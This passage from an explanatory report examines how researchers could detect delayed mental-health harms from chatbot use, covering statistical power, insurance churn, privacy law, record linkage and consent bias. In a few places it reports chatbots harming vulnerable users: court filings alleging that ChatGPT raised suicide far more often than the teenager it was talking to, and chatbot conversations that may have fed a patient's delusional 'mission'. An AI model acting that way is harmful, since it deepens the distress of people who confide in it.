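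Self-harm looks like the best outcome to study first, but mostly for statistical reasons. Medical codes miss some self-harm events. Suicidal thoughts are also strongly linked with heavy chatbot use, so even a study with plenty of events could mistake existing distress for an effect of the chatbot.

### Ordinary variation

Researchers who can't identify users can still look for a rise in the total number of cases, but that number varies by chance. A region of 10 million people would have an average of 3,000 first episodes a year. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of that count, about 55, or 1.8%. In 95% of years, the total would fall between about 2,890 and 3,110.

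If 5% of the region's people used a chatbot heavily and this raised their risk by half, the dilution formula gives 75 additional episodes, well within that range. For researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, it would have to be about 2.8 standard deviations, or 153 episodes, even if they knew exactly how many episodes to expect without it. If they estimated the expected number from the previous year's total, chance variation in both years would increase the rise they needed to about 217 episodes, or 7%.

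Real totals vary far more than chance alone would make them, because other things change too. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, counted 833,335 such visits at 3,184 American facilities between 2021 and 2025. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the monthly average fell from 3,800 in 2021 to 3,540 in 2022. That 7% fall is about ten times what chance would normally produce in counts this large, and ChatGPT was not released until 30 November 2022.

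The choice of denominator can also create a trend. Between 2024 and 2025, suspected suicide attempts in this age group rose from 73.3 to 78.9 per 10,000 emergency visits, an increase of nearly 8% that someone might blame on chatbots. But the number of suspected attempts rose by only about 2%, and most of the rate's increase came from a 5% fall in adolescents' total emergency visits. Singichetti and colleagues could not calculate rates per head because they did not know how many people the hospitals served.

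*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025. These figures make a sudden large rise in 2025 unlikely, but they don't rule out a harm to a small group or a harm offset by a fall in suicides for other reasons.

### Are the databases big enough?

Owners of American claims databases often advertise how many people the databases have ever covered. IQVIA's *PharMetrics® Plus Expanded* (2026) lists more than 350 million people since 2006, and the Sheps Center's *Database Description* gives more than 264 million for MarketScan, another commercial database. Many of those people left the databases long before ChatGPT existed. The Sentinel Initiative lists 541.5 million patient identifiers, about four times the number of people with medical and drug coverage whose data are still accumulating.

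The table therefore uses the number of people each source can follow at one time. It assumes 30 first episodes per 100,000 people a year and a true hazard ratio of 1.5. Detecting a harm of that size would require 660,000 person-years with perfect records and 23 million with poor ones.

| Source | People | First episodes a year | Time needed, perfect records | Time needed, poor records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
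| Sentinel, current members | 138.7 million | 42,000 | 2 days | 2 months |
| A German insurance database | 7.3 million | 2,200 | 5 weeks | 3 years |
| Danish registers | About 6 million | 1,800 | 6 weeks | 4 years |
| A Sentinel network that links claims and health records | 4.5 million | 1,350 | 8 weeks | 5 years |
| One English mental health trust | 0.9 million | 270 | 9 months | 25 years |

The figure for the German database is for 2015 and comes from *Representativeness and external comparability of the InGef research database*. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* describes the linked network. *Associations between rural/urban status, duration of untreated psychosis and mode of onset* describes the English trust, which is the only provider of specialist mental health care for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough.

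Sentinel is easily large enough, but its claims contain almost no information about chatbot use, so even the "poor records" column is too optimistic for it. Clinical notes contain some of this information, but the sources that include them are much smaller. The English trust also has no files on residents who never needed its care, so it can't tell how many of them use chatbots.

In a database as large as Sentinel, chance would no longer be the main concern. If researchers could identify chatbot users, they could detect a hazard ratio of 1.1 with about five weeks of data. But in the invented example of confounding, a modest difference in earlier depression produced a ratio of 1.38 even though chatbots caused no harm. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that systematic errors of this kind would remain even in an infinitely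 large study. A ratio of 1.1 from Sentinel could therefore be statistically convincing without being reliable evidence about chatbots.

Even with drugs, FDA often has to wait for enough people to take them before it can study their safety. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) lists 12 drugs for which FDA had planned safety studies when it approved them. For seven, FDA was still monitoring how many patients had started the drug to see whether a study was feasible. Chatbots have many users, but researchers can't count them in claims data.

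### Patients change insurers

Researchers can detect a harm that takes two years to appear only in people they can follow for two years. *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018* (Fang, Frean and colleagues, 2022) covers about three million members of Anthem, a large American insurer. Each year 21.5% of members left, and after five years only 25% had stayed without a break, or 35% counting people who had left and come back.

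A study that required a year of medical history and two years of follow-up would keep about half of Anthem's members (0.785³ ≈ 0.48). Young adults, who matter most for studying first-episode psychosis, left faster, at about 4% a month, so nearly 40% would be gone within a year. People who leave early still contribute some person-years, but those months are of little use for detecting a harm that appears later.

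People who are becoming ill may also be more likely to leave their insurer. In *Insurance Instability for Patients With Opioid Use Disorder*, about 30% of patients changed or lost their insurance in the year after diagnosis, a higher share than among similar patients with diabetes. Joanne, the invented patient from Ohio, was insured through her job. If she had lost that job in April because she was awake every night, her claims might have ended before her emergency visit in May, and she would have looked in the data like a healthy person who had changed insurers.

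Some databases reduce this problem. IQVIA can follow patients who move between the health plans that supply its data. The German database followed 73% of its 2015 members continuously through 2023, because only about 2.4% a year switched to another insurer. Danish registers lose people mainly when they die or emigrate.

### Companies change models

Claims reach IQVIA's database with a delay of four to six months, so a company may have replaced a model before the first relevant records arrive. FDA counts new users every year for drugs it approved within the past five to seven years, a much longer period than most chatbot models stay in use.

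Researchers can use the formula to decide whether to combine all the models from one year or test each version separately. Suppose a company releases four versions in a year, each in use for three months, and only one raises the risk, by 50%. The hazard ratio for the whole year would be about 1.13, and a study would need to follow about 8.7 million people to detect it. Testing each version separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for four tests, would require about 3.7 million. Separate tests are therefore better here, if researchers have accurate dates of use and the illness begins while the harmful version is still available.

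That second condition may often hold, because Morrin and colleagues describe a drift over days or weeks, which is short enough to connect an episode with a particular model. If the harm took a year to develop, a patient might have used all four versions before falling ill, and it would be impossible to tell from the dates alone which of them had contributed.

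## Who may link chatbot use to medical records?

To connect a psychotic episode with a particular chatbot model, a researcher needs the dates of both the episode and the chatbot use, which different organisations usually hold. For Joanne, the invented patient from Ohio, the insurer has the date she went to hospital, and the chatbot's maker has records of which model she used and on which nights. Different laws govern the two sets of records, so a researcher with permission to use one may have no way to get the other.

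| Holder | What it has | Main privacy rules in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Diagnoses, visits, dispensed drugs | HIPAA |
| Hospital or clinic | Notes, test results, diagnoses | HIPAA |
| Addiction treatment program | Treatment records | HIPAA and 42 CFR Part 2 |
| Chatbot company | Conversations, times, model versions | Its own terms, consumer protection law, some state laws |
| The user | Copies of her records and chats | She may share both |

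HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, covers insurers, most care providers and the contractors that handle data for them. According to Paubox (2026), a company that sells secure email to health care organisations, whether the law applies depends on who holds the data rather than on the data itself. So if Joanne's brother showed her chat log to the emergency doctor, who copied it into her file, HIPAA would protect the hospital's copy but not the original on the chatbot company's servers.

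Even a chatbot feature built for medical questions can fall outside HIPAA. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* told users that the law does not apply to consumer health products of that kind. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Some participants mistakenly believed that the law protected these conversations as it would a session with a licensed therapist.

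### What HIPAA allows

HIPAA lets insurers and hospitals give researchers data without asking each patient, but it doesn't require them to. The simplest route is to remove anything that could identify a person, and eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives two ways to do it. Under the "safe harbor" method, the holder deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, account numbers, internet addresses and every part of a date except the year. Joanne's prescription in January, her first conversations in February and her emergency visit in May would all be dated "2026", so a researcher could no longer tell which came first.

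Under the second method, a statistical expert determines and documents that the risk of identification is very small. This can preserve more detail. For example, the holder might shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which keeps the intervals between them. But researchers then wouldn't know which chatbot model was available at the time. The holder could solve this by adding the model's name to each period of use, but the name would also roughly reveal the true date.

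A limited data set is probably a better fit for a study of delayed harm. It leaves out names, account numbers and other direct identifiers but can keep exact dates, towns and full zip codes. The researcher has to sign an agreement that restricts who may use the data and forbids any attempt to identify or contact the patients.

Sometimes researchers need patients' names, usually to match two databases. According to HHS, the US health department, a review board can then waive the requirement for patients' permission if the study meets three conditions: the privacy risk is no more than minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and it would also be impracticable without the identifiable data. A board could reasonably accept that collecting signatures from a million insurance members is impracticable, but it might not accept the same argument for 300 patients at one clinic.

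Records of people who have died are easier to obtain. A researcher doesn't need permission or a waiver, but must assure the record holder that the research is only about people who have died and that it requires their records. This would help a study of suicides obtain records of those who died, but not of the living people in its comparison group. NIH, the US medical research agency, lists the same routes for health services research.

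None of these routes gives a researcher access to a chatbot company's logs. A HIPAA waiver removes a legal obstacle for the insurer, but the chatbot company can still refuse to share its data.

### Addiction records and Washington's law

A federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, further protects addiction treatment records. It covers federally supported programs that offer treatment for drug or alcohol problems. It usually wouldn't cover an ordinary emergency department, such as the one that treated the man who had taken psilocybin and talked to GPT-4o for six nights. Programs generally need a patient's written consent to disclose records, but they may release them for research without it, under conditions much like HIPAA's. Researchers may publish only aggregate results and need a review board's approval to link the records with other identifiable data. Prosecutors can't use the records against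 a patient without the patient's consent or a court order.

A chatbot study that left out addiction records would be less reliable, because drugs can cause psychosis and can also keep people awake and using a chatbot. Researchers faced this gap from 2013 to 2017, when the agency that runs Medicare removed claims about addiction from the files it gave them.

Washington state's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, covers many companies that HIPAA does not. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including much of what Joanne typed at night. A company needs consent to collect more of this information than its service requires, and separate consent to share it. People can demand that a company delete their information, and they can sue. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) says that some of what people provide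 through its health feature may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada.

The Washington law exempts some research that follows federal rules on human subjects. The exemption allows a company to take part in such research but doesn't require it to. Joanne, who lives in Ohio, would probably have no rights under the law.

### Europe and the Danish waiver

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether a hospital or a chatbot company holds the information. Either may process health data only under certain exceptions, including explicit consent and scientific research, provided that EU or national law allows the research and sets safeguards. The GDPR generally still applies when codes replace names if someone can reverse the codes.

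Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots after the legal office of the Central Denmark Region approved their study and waived patients' consent under the Danish Health Care Act. Danish studies that use only health records also don't need an ethics board's approval. The waiver let the researchers search the notes of all 53,974 patients, including any who would have refused. In return, they could not describe individual cases in detail, report the size of any group with fewer than five patients, or share the data.

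Hiding small counts works only if readers can't recover them by subtraction. Olsen and colleagues published the total of 38 patients and the sizes of the three largest groups (11, 6 and 5), which leaves 16 patients in seven hidden groups. Many combinations of seven numbers from one to four add up to 16, so readers can't work out the size of each group. If the researchers had hidden only one group, anyone could have found its size by subtracting the other groups from the total.

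The European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in March 2025, should make access to records more uniform across the EU. From March 2029, researchers will be able to apply to a national body for a permit to study medical records, insurance claims and other health data in a secure environment. They may take only anonymous results out of it. Patients will have the right to opt out. The regulation forbids using the data to refuse someone insurance or raise their premiums. It also covers data from wellness apps, which might include a chatbot sold for stress relief but probably not ChatGPT.

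### Matching Joanne without her name

Suppose Joanne's insurer and her chatbot company both agree to a study. They can link their data without telling each other anything about her.

1. The insurer and the company agree on a secret key, which they keep from everyone else.
2. Each writes Joanne's name, date of birth and sex in the same format and combines them with the key in a calculation called a keyed hash. The result is a token, a string of characters that looks random. The same details always give the same token, but nobody can work backwards from it to her name.
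3. Each sends its tokens to an independent matching service, with row numbers but no health or chat data. The service gives every row a study number and uses the same number for two rows whose tokens match.
4. The insurer and the company send their data, labelled only with study numbers, to a secure environment. Approved researchers can analyse the data there but can't download them.
5. Staff check the results before release and hold back any table with very small counts.

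The key is necessary because names and birth dates are easy to guess. Without it, anyone with a list of voters could hash every entry and look for the resulting tokens. Numbering every row, matched or not, also matters because numbering only the matched people would show the insurer which of its members used the chatbot.

HIPAA complicates the second step because its safe harbor method doesn't allow codes derived from information about the person, such as a token made from her name. Accountable's HIPAA compliance guide, *45 CFR 164.514 Explained*, advises data holders who want to use keyed hashing to rely on an expert's determination and guard the key closely.

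Matching will also miss some people. If the insurer lists a woman as Joanne and the chatbot company lists her as Jo, her two records get unrelated tokens. Linkers reduce this problem by making several tokens from different combinations of personal details, but a company that has only an email address can't make most of them.

Matching could miss some users and still be useful. In the earlier example, 30% of people use a chatbot, and their risk of a first psychotic episode is 1.5 times as high as other people's. If matching finds 70% of the users and the rest are counted as non-users, the measured ratio falls to about 1.42, and the study needs about 390 episodes instead of 227. The clinical notes in that example identified one user in 20 and wrongly labelled one non-user in 1,000 as a user, so a study using them needed about 7,800 episodes.

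The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, cites the FDA's Sentinel network as a model for studying chatbots. Sentinel's members keep their own data and return only results. This works for drugs because one insurer usually has both a patient's prescriptions and diagnoses, but different companies hold chatbot records and diagnoses. If OpenAI reported that 5% of its users talked to ChatGPT every night, and an insurer reported 300 first episodes of psychosis, nobody could tell how many people were in both groups. A Sentinel for chatbots would still need tokens, or a more elaborate form of encryption, to link each person's chatbot and medical records.

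### What can still identify someone

Removing names offers little protection when the event is rare and the date is exact. In an area of 500,000 people, we would expect about 150 first psychotic episodes a year, or one every two or three days. A colleague who remembered the day Joanne was taken to hospital could probably find her row in the research file and read how many hours she had spent with a chatbot in April. If the file gave only the year, he would have about 150 rows to choose from. But a zip code with 30,000 residents would have only about nine episodes a year, so if the file also gave zip codes, the year and her age might be enough to identify her row.

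The times of conversations can identify people too. Two users will rarely have started conversations at the same few times, such as 1:12 on Monday, 2:47 on Tuesday and 3:05 on Thursday, so the company could use its own logs to recognise almost any user and then learn her diagnosis. Weekly totals of conversations would reduce this risk and would usually be precise enough for studying a harm that builds up over months.

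Chat text is much harder to make safe. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a stranger could learn from one conversation. The researchers took 240 profiles from a national health survey and had one AI model play each person while another played the chatbot. They instructed the first model to keep personal information private by default. A separate model then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 characteristics, such as age, occupation and use of medication.

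That model could recover 33% to 41% of each profile. When it offered an answer, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about the person's mental health, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive. Longer conversations did not expose noticeably more.

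The people in these conversations were simulated, and guessing that someone is a depressed receptionist does not reveal her name. But a linked file would also contain her admission date and town, and real users have far more than one conversation. So most studies should probably leave the text with the company, which could use software to label each conversation by purpose and release only the label, week, length and model version. Researchers would then have to trust the company's labels, and could not see whether Joanne or the chatbot first suggested her mission.

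### Who agrees to linkage?

Researchers can avoid many of these legal problems by asking people for permission. The best evidence on how people might respond comes from a survey about a different kind of data. *Linking financial and public records with health care data* (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2024) describes the survey, which was meant to find out whether health plan members would let researchers add credit and public records to their medical records to predict suicide risk more accurately. The added records show events such as bankruptcy, divorce and arrest.

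The survey went to 7,720 members, and 743 answered. Of those, 65.1%, or about 484 people, were willing to link their data. The true figure for everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if all the people who didn't answer would have refused, to 97%, if all of them would have agreed. People who don't answer a survey about data sharing seem more likely to refuse than to agree, so 65.1% is probably too high.

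Trust in the health plan was the strongest predictor of willingness to link data, so fewer people may agree to a study that requires them to trust a chatbot company. People who had been through events such as a serious financial setback were more willing to link their data, so volunteers for a chatbot study might be more troubled than other users. The survey did not ask about sharing conversations about suicidal thoughts, which are more intimate than a credit record.

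Selective consent biases results most when researchers ask for consent after people have fallen ill. Suppose chatbots have no effect on psychosis, and 90 of 300,000 users and 210 of 700,000 non-users have a first episode, which is 30 per 100,000 in both groups. Healthy people consent at the same rate whether or not they use chatbots. But patients who used a chatbot consent more often than other patients, because they want to know whether it harmed them and the others see little reason to take part.

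| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people who consent | 60% | 60% |
| People with a first episode who consent | 80% | 40% |
| First episodes in the study | 72 | 84 |
| Rate in the study, per 100,000 | 40 | 20 |

The study would report that chatbots double the risk. The error could also make chatbots appear to halve the risk. This would happen if only 30% of the users who fell ill consented, perhaps because many believed their conversations were secret, while 60% of the non-users who fell ill did. The rates would then be 15 for users and 30 for non-users.

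Asking everyone before anyone falls ill removes most of this distortion, because people can't base their decision on an illness they haven't had. If Joanne had agreed in January, her data would have stayed in the study after her admission in May unless she withdrew. This is practical under HIPAA because, as HHS notes, permission for research can last until the study ends or have no expiry date. The volunteers would still differ from other people, so the results might not apply to everyone, but the comparison among them would be much fairer.

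### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI has already begun to connect conversations with medical records. In January 2026, it gave a limited group of users a health section in ChatGPT, and in July it extended the feature to adults across the United States. Users can connect records from hospitals and clinics, as well as sleep and activity data from their phones. b.well (2026), which supplies the connection, says users explicitly authorise the connection. According to Paubox, b.well can draw on clinical notes, pharmacy networks and Medicare claims, and also supplies Google, Samsung and Perplexity.

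OpenAI has changed the terms considerably since January. According to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company first created a separate space for health conversations because health information is sensitive, but people with access to that space had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT.

| 2026 | Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Whether conversations that use them can train OpenAI's models |
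|---|---|---|
| January | Only in the separate health space | No |
| July | In any conversation, with permission | No, whatever the user's settings |
| November | In any conversation, with permission | Yes, depending on the user's settings |

OpenAI still promises not to train its models on the connected records themselves or use them to target advertisements. But it has made permission easier to give. In July, ChatGPT asked users by default before using their records. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, new connections since September have followed the user's general plugin setting, which allows "low-risk actions" by default.

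Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center had warned in January that "ChatGPT can change the terms of its service at any time", according to The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*. The November change supports her warning. A researcher who planned a five-year study around OpenAI's terms would face the same uncertainty as ChatGPT's users.

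For users who connect every available source, OpenAI may now hold most of the data that a study of delayed harm would need. If Joanne had connected her phone and her hospital's patient portal, one account could contain her conversations, the model versions she used, her hours of sleep, her prescriptions and her emergency visit. But people who choose to connect their records may be more interested in their health, or more trusting, than other users. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI keeps the conversations but deletes the synced records within 30 days. If a patient became suspicious of the chatbot as she fell ill and disconnected her records, the study would lose her medical data.

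Outside researchers have no access under these terms. OpenAI's notice allows disclosure to its contractors, the authorities, and third parties the user chooses to share information with, and during a business transaction such as a sale of the company. It does not list independent researchers or mention studying whether conversations affect health. Users can export their own data and give them to a researcher, but a study that relied on this would again be limited to volunteers.

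OpenAI's connection to Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, is part of a different product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). Hospitals buy this product for their staff under contracts that support compliance with HIPAA. A clinician can ask it what has changed since a patient's last visit. The connection can't alter a record, and it shows clinicians only charts they are already allowed to see, according to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*. Neither document describes linking a patient's private conversations to her hospital chart, so the Epic connection would not reveal that Joanne had been talking to ChatGPT at home.

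### Should companies have to open their logs?

The Center for Humane Technology argues that chatbot companies should build a shared system through which independent researchers can query their data. Researchers now need inside contacts and one-off arrangements to get access, it says. They also depend on the company's goodwill, which may make them hesitate to publish unflattering results. The group is not neutral, since it advised the lawyers for the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. But his case illustrates the problem. Court filings allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, and the public learned of this allegation only because his parents found the conversations and sued.

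The group hopes companies will cooperate and wants people to donate their logs in case the companies don't. It does not call for a law, but its argument lends some support to one. A company that expects bad results has the most reason to refuse, and donated logs come only from people willing to share them. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, including serious harm to mental well-being. However, it applies only to services the European Commission has designated, and it doesn't link their data to health records.

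OpenAI has opposed compelled access in a copyright lawsuit. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered it to give 20 million de-identified conversations to The New York Times and other publishers that were suing it. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer. The comparison with doctors is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out research, because review boards already let researchers study doctors' records without patients' consent.

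A stronger objection is that people might stop confiding in chatbots if they knew that researchers could link their conversations to their medical records. Nearly two-thirds of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody else, so some of them might then tell no one. Kwesi and colleagues' interviews suggest that some people speak freely because they wrongly think the law protects them. Leaving them mistaken in order to keep their trust would be hard to defend. People would have less to fear if researchers could see only dates, amounts of use and model versions, although someone with suicidal thoughts may not find that reassuring.

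Insurers might also misuse linked data. American law prevents most health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of an illness. Life and disability insurers have more freedom to ask about psychiatric history, and HIPAA generally doesn't cover them. A disability insurer assessing an applicant might want to know that she had spent three hours a night telling a chatbot she couldn't cope. In the linkage described above, Joanne's health insurer never receives her chat data, and a law that compelled access to such data could forbid any insurer to seek them.

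Police requests are harder to prevent. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked in January how OpenAI would handle them and whether it would tell the user. He was especially concerned about people who discuss reproductive health. OpenAI's November notice allows disclosure to meet a legal obligation or to protect the public's safety, and contains no promise to tell the user. Crawford also told Axios that each company sets its own rules for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Researchers, unlike chatbot companies, can get a certificate of confidentiality from NIH, which generally lets them refuse to hand over identifiable research data even under a subpoena. That would protect the linked file, but police could still ask the company for the original conversations.
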